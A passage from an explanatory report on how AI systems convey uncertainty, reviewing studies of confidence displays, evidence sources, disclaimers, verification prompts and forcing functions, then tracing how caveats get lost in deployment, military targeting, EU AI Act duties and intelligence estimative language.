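None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Word-level marks raised agreement with the AI by about 6 points both when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the increase in overreliance offset the reduction in underreliance.

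The marks may have raised agreement because people took the unshaded words as approved. When a model gives high probability to the words of a wrong answer, the display shades very little of that answer red. Because token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts, the display could also shade "limit" only because "deadline" was another likely word. Some participants called the shading "visual noise".

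Other experiments with highlighting have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues describe one by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. In another experiment, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster. Highlighting likely edits seems better than highlighting improbable words, since it shows people where they will probably have work to do. But it requires data on what people change, which a developer may not have for medical or legal questions.

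The diagram of relations between claims made people less likely to check answers elsewhere. Those who saw it searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% for those without a display, and clicked fewer links. The size of the fall in clicks is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an overall click rate of 31.8% for the group, but 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, and the overall rate can't be higher than both. One participant didn't check because the tool had seemed to summarise "all key information". An orderly diagram may make an answer look as if someone has already examined it, although every number in the diagram came from the model that wrote the answer.

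Checking less need not be harmful if people skip checks on answers that are right. People who saw the diagram ran searches to check 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones. Those who saw the whole-answer bar reported doing so for 51.2% of the wrong answers and 39.7% of the right ones. But people without any display also reported checking somewhat more of the wrong answers (57.0% against 48.3%, not a significant difference), so the displays may explain only part of the pattern. The extra searches also didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because the questions were so hard. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half of the answers wrong.

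Both the whole-answer bar and the diagram made people feel less confident, and the diagram had the larger effect. This was probably an improvement, because people without a display rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 while getting a third of the questions wrong, although a five-point rating doesn't translate directly into a probability.

Villavicencio and colleagues also suggest that the diagram made people more confident in the AI's answers, but their results conflict. In the main analysis, the groups did not differ significantly, and the diagram group had the lowest average (3.44). In a later exploratory analysis, the same group had the highest (3.52).

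The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused any of these effects, because the three displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty. A bar chart for each word, for example, might have worked differently from red shading. The researchers defend letting the displays differ in these ways because real systems would too. That makes the results more useful for choosing between these displays than for designing a new one.

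### What people think "85% confident" means

The arithmetic of overriding holds only if users read a score as the chance that an answer is right, but many don't. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American AI users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups of confidence displays. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

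Each of these readings would lead the tenant to treat "28 days, 85% confident" differently. If she takes 85% as the chance that the limit is 28 days, she should look up the rule. If she takes it as the share of the answer that is accurate, she might assume that the number is right and some minor detail is wrong. If she takes it as agreement with a source, the limit could still be out of date, because the source may be old. If she thinks it means that the system has already checked the answer, she has no reason to do anything. Even a perfectly calibrated score could therefore mislead her under three of the four readings.

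Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact. Some objected that a percentage was vague unless the system explained how it had calculated it. One said that for a question about medication, high confidence wouldn't be enough and "I would want it to be 100%", a level of certainty that no system could truthfully report.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Most thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health (79%) or legal matters (77%). Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking answers. Looking things up online and reading the chatbot's sources were among the most common. People seem to want a confidence display more than they want to ask for one, though these are self-reports and may overstate how much people check.

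In the final part of the study, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. It explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a display:

- a high-confidence or low-confidence label, either as small text or in a larger bubble;
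- a percentage, which was 85% for high confidence and 30% for low;
- source icons alone;
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. The researchers varied the displayed confidence separately from correctness, so it carried no information about the answer, but it affected ratings almost exactly as much as whether the answer was right or wrong. Both effects were small, and even people who saw low confidence tended to think the answer was accurate.

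The type of display mattered little. Small text labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Lower trust is appropriate when many of the answers are wrong, so this result doesn't count against percentages. Source icons with a sentence about confidence got the highest ratings for giving people enough information to judge the answer. But participants saw a still image and couldn't open the sources, so these ratings reflect how informative the display looked.

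When the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust. Among people who had seen a confidence display, trust fell by 1.42 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 if it was right. This is weak evidence against displays, because the tenant needs the score beside "28 days" when she is deciding whether to check the limit, before she learns that it is wrong. The experiment didn't ask anyone to make such a decision.

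It would be more troubling if displays had no effect on how people judged the system afterwards, because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer 30% confidence deserves more trust than one that gives it 85%. The test of display types doesn't measure this, because it averages over high and low confidence. In a separate analysis, trust fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones (0.57 points against 0.41, averaging over right and wrong answers). Part of this gap may be because high-confidence answers made a better first impression, so people's ratings had further to fall.

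Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should perhaps make confidence displays conservative, because people react so badly to confident errors. That would protect trust in the system, but users would check or override more correct answers. If the system in the worked case gave low scores to half of its high-scoring answers, users would check or override 30 more answers, about 28 of them correct. A calibrated display that people understand would serve users better.

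### Showing the evidence

Unlike a score, a source indicator gives people something to check. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same page. They chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdicts varied in correctness and certainty.

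| Verdicts | How often people used them |
| --- | --- |
| Certainty above 50% | 62.6% |
| Certainty below 50% | 46.5% |
| Correct | 73.4% |
| Incorrect | 35.7% |

People used high-certainty verdicts more often, but whether a verdict was correct affected their use of it more than twice as much. They evidently learned something about the claims beyond the certainty percentage, probably from the documents. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the system's certainty in 31.0%. Nearly two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, so putting the text on the same page probably encouraged people to read it.

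The 16-point effect of certainty is hard to interpret because there were only eight claims, two for each of the four combinations of correctness and certainty. The claims with low certainty may also have had weaker or more confusing evidence, so some people may have rejected those verdicts without looking at the percentage.

The percentages could easily confuse people. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, and the system rated it false with 31% certainty. Since the only possible verdicts were "true" and "false", someone who read 31% as the probability that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was more likely true. But the researchers had based the certainty on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability between the two verdicts. One common way to turn entropy into a certainty score is to subtract it, in bits,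 from one. On that scale, a verdict to which the model gave a probability of more than 81% could score only 31%. A developer who showed the public such a score as "certainty" would invite the misreadings that came up in the interviews.

Some participants also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or why the system was more or less certain. Neither kind changed how often people used the verdict, but explanations did reduce reading. Of the people who had one, 55–57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Some people used the explanations to find errors in the system's logic, while others found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. Sun's thesis also reprints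 this experiment as a chapter, so it doesn't provide a second set of results.

The experiment's conditions favoured evidence. The researchers chose the documents, told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable and hid where they came from. Some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics, which is a poor guide because anyone can make up a number. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any. In early trials, people asked to judge the claims directly tended to read the documents and ignore the AI system. That may have been sensible, because a user who has short, readable evidence may not need the system's verdict or its confidence.

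Evidence that people could check against something in front of them also helped in the trivia tournament. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one round, a team preferred one AI system's correct answer at 80% confidence to another's at 95%, because the less confident system had cited the question's text.

### Doubts that don't fit a percentage

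So far we have discussed doubt about whether a statement is true. Professionals who use AI systems also have other kinds of doubt. *Beyond Quantification* (2025) is about the need to go beyond numbers when dealing with uncertainty in professional AI systems.

A solicitor might use an AI system to advise a tenant. The system can give a probability that the time limit is 28 days. The solicitor may also wonder whether the tenant really wants to stay in the flat, or whether a firm letter would be fair to a landlord who has been ill. The system could print "70%" beside its advice on the letter, but it would be unclear what the 70% referred to. The number can't be calibrated, because no event will show whether the letter was fair.

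A single number can also leave out the reason for doubt when there is an event to predict. The system might be 60% sure of the deadline because the rules are ambiguous, or because the date on the decision letter is illegible. In the first case the solicitor should look for earlier rulings, and in the second she should ring the tribunal. A sentence giving the reason would help her more than extra precision in the percentage.

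Vague words hide disagreement. Research cited by Warren and colleagues in their study of chatbot displays finds large differences in what people mean by phrases such as "very confident". Suppose two solicitors agree that a tenant has "a reasonable chance" on appeal, but one means 40% and the other 75%. If an appeal costs £1,000 and winning is worth £2,000 to the tenant, she should appeal only if her chance is above 50%. The first solicitor should therefore advise against it and the second should advise her to go ahead. If they used numbers, they would see at once that they disagree and could work out why. If they also recorded those numbers, they could learn over the years which of them was better calibrated.

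This reply is convincing when there is a definite event to predict, but it doesn't help with the fairness of the letter. The interviews also show that numbers can hide disagreement too, since people who all read "85% confident" may think it measures different things. "85% likely that the limit is 28 days" names the event, so it would leave much less room for such disagreement.

A system can give a probability for its answer and describe its other doubts in words. It could tell a tenant's solicitor that the time limit for appealing is 80% likely to be 28 days, that it couldn't read the date on the decision letter, and that it hasn't considered whether an appeal is in the tenant's interest. She would then know how much to rely on the 28-day limit, whom to ring about the date, and what to ask her client.

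## How does the way a system is deployed decide whether its doubts reach the user?

An AI system's doubt reaches the user only if every step between them passes it on. Most people use a model through a product that an operator (a company or other organisation) has built on a developer's model. The operator writes the instructions that the model receives before each question and decides what appears on the screen. The answer may then pass through a summary and into someone else's document before anyone acts on it.

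Suppose the tenant asks her question on a housing charity's help page, and a caseworker there later writes to her landlord.

| Step | Wording at this point | What happened to the doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model, without special instructions | "Probably 28 days, about 80%. The rules may have changed recently, so check them." | Complete |
| Operator's instructions: "Be brief and don't give percentages" | "The limit is 28 days. The rules may have changed recently." | The number and the advice to check have gone |
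| Interface, which shows one line and a "read more" link | "The limit is 28 days." | The caveat is one click away |
| AI summary in the caseworker's inbox | "Tenant has 28 days to appeal." | The caveat has gone |
| Caseworker's letter | "My client has 28 days to appeal and intends to do so." | A professional now appears to vouch for the number |

Nobody in this chain lies, and each change has a sensible reason. But someone who reads the letter can't tell that the caseworker hasn't looked up the 28-day figure, and nothing in it prompts her to ask. If each of the four later steps had an 80% chance of keeping the caveat, all four would keep it only 41% of the time.

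A caveat is probably more likely to be kept when it is part of the claim. For example, "Probably 28 days, not yet checked" fits in an inbox summary or a calendar entry. A separate sentence about recent rule changes is easy to cut because the claim still reads well without it.

Sources can also be missing from the answers users see. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable and drew a reply from the user. By their count, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Their detector overcounts these appeals, since about a third of its matches in a small manual check were false. After correcting for this, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

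In the released records from Perplexity, an AI search engine, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no link or source attached. Some of the missing sources may have been on the user's screen, since sharing or exporting a conversation could have removed the links. A colleague who received the shared copy would then see an answer that appears to cite sources but doesn't include them.

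### What developers ask for and what users see

Developers' published rules mostly govern the first step. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have.

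The ranking doesn't show how much better one kind of answer is than another, so it can't determine whether to hedge at 80% confidence. A hedge makes a right answer somewhat worse and a wrong answer somewhat less bad. At 80%, right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so hedging is worthwhile only if it helps a wrong answer more than four times as much as it hurts a right one. A hedge could easily help that much when £5,000 is at stake, but the tenant may not have told the model about the money.

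Both companies also let operators change many of a model's default behaviors, within limits that include not deceiving users in harmful ways. An instruction to be brief would hardly count as deception, but it can still keep the caveat from reaching the tenant.

The warnings users saw were much less specific than these rules. Through 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all displayed a standing notice near the conversation that the system could make mistakes, but none normally showed a probability beside each answer. The notice is part of the page rather than the answer, so it is lost when someone copies the text into an email.

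### Standing disclaimers

A warning on every answer doesn't help users distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the tenant thinks a system is right 90% of the time, the warning gives her no reason to change that estimate for any particular answer. As a signal of which answers are right, it has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. It could still be useful to someone who thought the system was never wrong, since it would lower their confidence in all of its answers.

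Obeying the warning would also be slow. Checking 100 answers at ten minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, while checking only 12 that the system flagged as doubtful takes two hours. People who see the same warning every day and usually find nothing wrong have a good reason to stop reading it.

Disclaimers inside the answer could in principle be more selective. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models, three times each, and counted the answers containing an explicit statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

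The decline is real on this definition, but the averages should be read with care. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the 2024 average gives each model equal weight, most of it comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, so most of the other models had almost stopped including them by then. Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers on answers about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and the four 2025 models average about 10%.

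The old disclaimers weren't a good guide to errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of its answers about medication and drug interactions, though its answers about drugs were probably not so much safer. The models tested on images added disclaimers more often to high-risk images, such as mammograms with suspicious features, but a model doesn't necessarily misread a mammogram because it looks suspicious.

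Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the severity of the case. The adapted part could help, but any wording repeated in every answer would have the same weakness as other standing warnings. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether seeing a disclaimer changes how users behave.

Their definition also left out advice to see a doctor, which makes a large difference to the results. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 questions from real patients about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. Grok 3, which was tested in both studies, gave no disclaimers by the narrow definition, but 89% of its answers to the patients' questions contained an explicit or urgent referral.

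The referrals became more urgent as the patients' symptoms became more serious, as they should. But a referral reflects the patient's risk and is a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be wrong. For example, a model that tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance should be very sure of that advice. Three of the models also gave an explicit referral for most low-urgency questions, so many patients with minor complaints will have received much the same sentence as those with moderate ones.

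Two smaller tests looked at which answers carry disclaimers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no linear correlation, for DeepSeek R1, between how often a case drew a disclaimer and how often it drew a potentially harmful answer, though it used only ten fictional cases, too few to settle much. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. For ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rates were 100% and zero. Recent models do still give disclaimers, but a user can't infer much from their absence.

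It is also unclear whether disclaimers make people check answers. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about five health problems. Seven of the answers had disclaimers, which had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The answers also differed in accuracy and tone, in combinations that make it impossible to isolate the disclaimers' effect. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

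In the larger experiment, reported in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues systematically varied these features and asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI search answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify. Neither a disclaimer urging them to verify nor cited sources made people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. They were more likely to verify answers they already doubted, and less likely to verify answers that cited a highly credible source.

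Knor and colleagues warn that cues to verify may make people less critical. The result for credible sources supports this, but the disclaimer result doesn't show that the disclaimer reduced checking, only that it didn't increase it. Being less critical of an answer that cites a credible source may even be reasonable, because a reputable source makes the answer more likely to be right, provided that the source contains what the answer attributes to it.

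### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

A deployment also sets the tone in which the model talks. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people trust false information and whether a way to check it would help. They told 477 participants that they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a wrong answer, in a more or less conversational style. The assistant came in four versions:

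- one offered no way to verify the answer;
- one showed a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect;
- one had a verification button that participants had to click before they could go on;
- one had the same kind of button but left the choice to them.

People found the answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human intuition and judgement. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the study and was written for Penn State, where Sundar works. One of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, and Sundar and Liao say a conversational style made people trust even claims like that more.

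The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, and nearly half of people clicked it when doing so was optional.

These results favour buttons over icons, but not conclusively. People who clicked the optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with, as in Knor's experiment, which could explain some of the difference between them and the others. The assistant's answers were also all wrong, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, and a button that made people equally suspicious of right answers would have produced the same result. A better test would mix right and wrong answers and see whether checking helps people tell them apart.

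With the optional button, slightly more than half of users also ended up with a false answer they hadn't verified. That seems a strong reason to require the check for a question about cancer treatment, though a required click would mostly annoy people asking about snake plants.

### Answering or checking first

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to go through a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

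*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with a simulated AI. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In one design, people made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds before the advice appeared. In the third, the advice appeared only if they clicked for it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure.

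The table shows how participants did on the first part of the task. The row for meals the AI got right is calculated from the other figures, so it is approximate.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
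| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced overreliance a good deal, but people still did much worse on the meals that the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 on the three-quarters that it got right. Forcing is therefore most worthwhile when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. The confidence percentage made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone.

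The 30-second wait would take up 50 minutes a day for someone who consults an AI system 100 times. Answering first takes as long as the user needs to find an answer, which might be a few seconds for a meal and an hour for a legal question. It also requires some knowledge. The tenant could guess "14 days" before seeing the system's 28, but her guess would be worth very little. A step that opened the tribunal's rules would take her ten minutes and could settle the question.

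People who saw the advice immediately found the system less complex than people in the forcing designs did. Across designs, people also tended to rate trust and preference lower when they did better on the cases the AI got wrong. A company that chooses a version by user ratings could therefore easily choose the one that misleads users most.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar but weaker pattern. Forcing helped both groups spot the ingredient the AI had missed, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement.

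Asking the right question may work better than adding a delay. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task, and the draft it produced, before accepting the result. One group first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a step in the plan were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

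The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, users found the "what if" questions more helpful. Asking users which design they prefer would again have led to the wrong choice.

For the tenant's question, a check on assumptions might be whether the 28 days run from the date on the decision or the day she received it. She can read this in seconds and look up the answer.

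Existing studies give no reason to assume that a particular design will help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies and found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance in 7, made it worse in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. Twenty of the studies used multi-step procedures, in which people typically answer before they see the AI's advice. Ordinary chatbots don't ask for the user's answer first, so these studies may understate how much people defer to chatbots.

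### How often users question answers

In experiments, researchers ask people to judge an answer, but Biswas and Lin studied what users did unprompted in 98,007 English-language conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They used an AI model to classify the message that followed each answer. If the tenant replied "Where does it say that?", it would count as checking, while "My letter says 14 days" would count as challenging and a request for help drafting the appeal would count as accepting.

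Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers that contained something to question and got a relevant reply from the user, or about 22% of all answers in the sample. The first rate was 30.3% in conversations that users had shared publicly and 25.2% in ChatGPT conversations that users had donated.

Users' questioning was concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common for technical help (14.0%) and looking for information (12.4%) than for writing (5.2%). This may be because running faulty code produces an error message, while a wrong date in an essay produces no similar warning.

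Questioning one answer didn't seem to lead people to question the next. People were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before, but most of this gap exists because some conversations contain more questioning throughout. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the gap disappeared or shrank to a few points, depending on conversation length and the method.

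Users were only slightly more likely to question an answer if its wording was uncertain. Relative to accepting it, they were about 10% more likely to check it and about 4% more likely to challenge it. If users normally checked 10 answers for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11 for every 70 when the wording was uncertain. In technical conversations, users checked 8% more and challenged 14% less. The subject and stage of the conversation predicted what users did better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted it well.

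These are associations, and models may use uncertain wording more on questions that would attract doubt anyway. But the small size of the association also doesn't show that hedges fail, because chat logs leave out much of what a careful user would do:

- They don't record clicks on sources or visits to other websites. If the tenant reads the tribunal's rules, finds that 28 days is right and asks for a draft appeal, the log shows that she accepted the answer without checking.
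- They show nothing when the user leaves. Biswas and Lin had to exclude answers with no reply, and the last answer in a conversation may be the one that the user acts on.
- They don't show whether the answer was right. A user who accepts 100 right answers is relying on the system appropriately, and one who challenges them all is not.

In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reported more internet searches after first-person hedges. The chatbot logs would not show such searches. The checking they do record is mostly people asking the chatbot about its own answer, and asking "Are you sure?" is a weak check when the same model replies.

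The classification is also uncertain. A reviewer agreed with 89% of a sample of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many cases the classifier missed. So 28.7% is a reasonable estimate of how often users openly question a chatbot, but it could be far from the share of answers they verify.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

A clear caveat does not help someone who has no time to act on it. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relates Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's account of a US Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of an AI system at first but came to accept it. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little indication of why the system had flagged them.

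Manson also describes the growth of the Maven Smart System, the platform at the centre of US military AI. The system now takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

Suppose 20 people reviewed these targets, each on an eight-hour shift. They would have nearly ten minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, but less than two at 5,000. At the higher rate, a forced 30-second pause would take up about a quarter of the time for each target, and reviewers could spend ten minutes on fewer than one target in five. The military would need five times as many reviewers to give each target as much time as before.

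In their puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave found that a time limit didn't make people follow wrong advice more often, so time pressure alone may not explain the targeter's behaviour. But their participants could check an answer with some arithmetic, whereas the targeter could see little of the evidence the system had relied on. More time would have helped him only if he could also have seen that evidence.

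This secondhand account of one person's experience doesn't show how many of the targets he accepted were wrong, or whether anyone caught errors later. The military says that commanders always make the final decision. But if the targeter's "accept" reaches a commander as a human judgement, it may reassure him more than it should, much as the caseworker's letter would reassure a reader about the 28 days.

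There is little public evidence on how much doubt would be appropriate. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 and are the most recent public ones, so the gap may have changed since. Identifying an object is also only one part of choosing a target.

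The same commentary notes that precise coordinates and ranked lists can encourage operators to defer too much to a system. It argues that haste can also have the opposite effect, because operators who don't know how a model fails may learn to distrust it and work around it. Either way, operators would be relying on a general impression of the system instead of the merits of each target.

### What the EU AI Act requires

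The European Union's AI Act puts some of these concerns into law for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and the courts. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, the metric used to measure it and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

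None of this obliges a provider to show how doubtful a particular answer is. "92% accurate" in a manual is more informative than "can make mistakes", but like a standing disclaimer, it applies equally to every answer. The manual also goes to the organisation that deploys the system, so the person who receives the answer may never see it.

The duty on automation bias is also hard to meet through awareness alone. The targeter was sceptical at first but didn't stay that way. To take the duty seriously, a provider would probably have to show the evidence behind each recommendation, and an employer would have to give reviewers enough time to read it.

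These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

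Even then, many doubtful answers will fall outside the high-risk rules. If the tenant lived in Ireland and asked a general chatbot about her deadline, her question would not make the chatbot high-risk, although a system that helped the court interpret the law in her case could be. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not protect the targeter, or an intelligence analyst, from an answer that was missing its caveat.

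## What are intelligence analysts taught about uncertainty, and does the teaching work?

Intelligence agencies teach analysts to use a fixed set of words for how likely a judgement is to be true, and to rate separately how well founded it is. In tests, readers have still disagreed widely about what some of the words mean. Short courses in probability have improved people's forecasts, but there seems to be no evidence yet that they help people judge an AI system's answers.

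### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence officials assessed whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia that year and concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board behind the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

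Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. They had all approved the same sentence, whose wording hid their disagreement about whether war was likely. This was the board's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the others had the same flaw.

Sherman Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give words such as "probable" numerical meanings. They dropped their first table, which had 11 phrases, because the evidence in most estimates couldn't support such fine distinctions. The final version had five: "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate, and ruled that it must never be modified, as in "serious possibility".

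Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted the scheme, and one thought it gave language a bogus precision. Their best argument, which Kent accepted with regret, was that many readers would ignore the definitions. He also could not enforce them, since a drafter could hardly tell the head of the CIA that a phrase he had just added was forbidden. Kent gave up on printing the table in the estimates.

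The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports an early survey of analysts and policy staff. The most common reading of "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff, but only about half of each group came within 10 points of their group's figure. Members of each group agreed more about "highly likely". About 80% came within 10 points of their group's most common reading, which was 90% for analysts and 80% for policy staff.

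Many forecasts contained no word of doubt. Kesselman (2008) found that the most common estimative word in 58 years of US assessments was "will", which appeared more than 700 times and, taken literally, means a 100% probability.

### The warnings missing from the Iraq dossier

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the body that produces the UK's highest-level intelligence assessments. After the Iraq War, Lord Butler led a review of the intelligence, and the Independent published an edited text of his report as *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004).

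Butler found that the JIC's assessments had warned readers how little intelligence lay behind some judgements, and that the dossier left these warnings out. Ministers had seen them in the original assessments, but the public had no way of knowing about them. For example, the JIC knew that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used in gas centrifuges to enrich uranium. The dossier didn't mention this, which made the tubes look more like evidence of a nuclear programme.

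The review found no deliberate distortion and concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. Checking each sentence against the JIC's judgements would therefore have found little to correct, yet readers thought the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. PBS (2004) quotes Butler calling the missing warnings "a serious failing".

Doubts could also get lost before an assessment left the JIC. Its papers opened with "Key Judgements", which sometimes omitted qualifications that appeared later in the text. A busy reader could miss subtle qualifications, such as the use of "the intelligence indicates" rather than "the intelligence shows". A claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes appeared in both the JIC's assessment and the dossier, but neither made clear whether it referred to battlefield munitions or missiles.

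Better caveats would not have fixed the intelligence itself. Checks after the war cast doubt on a high proportion of the human sources and their reports. The JIC's assessments of whether Iraq had plague as a weapon also moved between "possibly" and "probably" over the years, with little new intelligence. Readers learn little from a careful choice between those words if nothing in the evidence explains the change.

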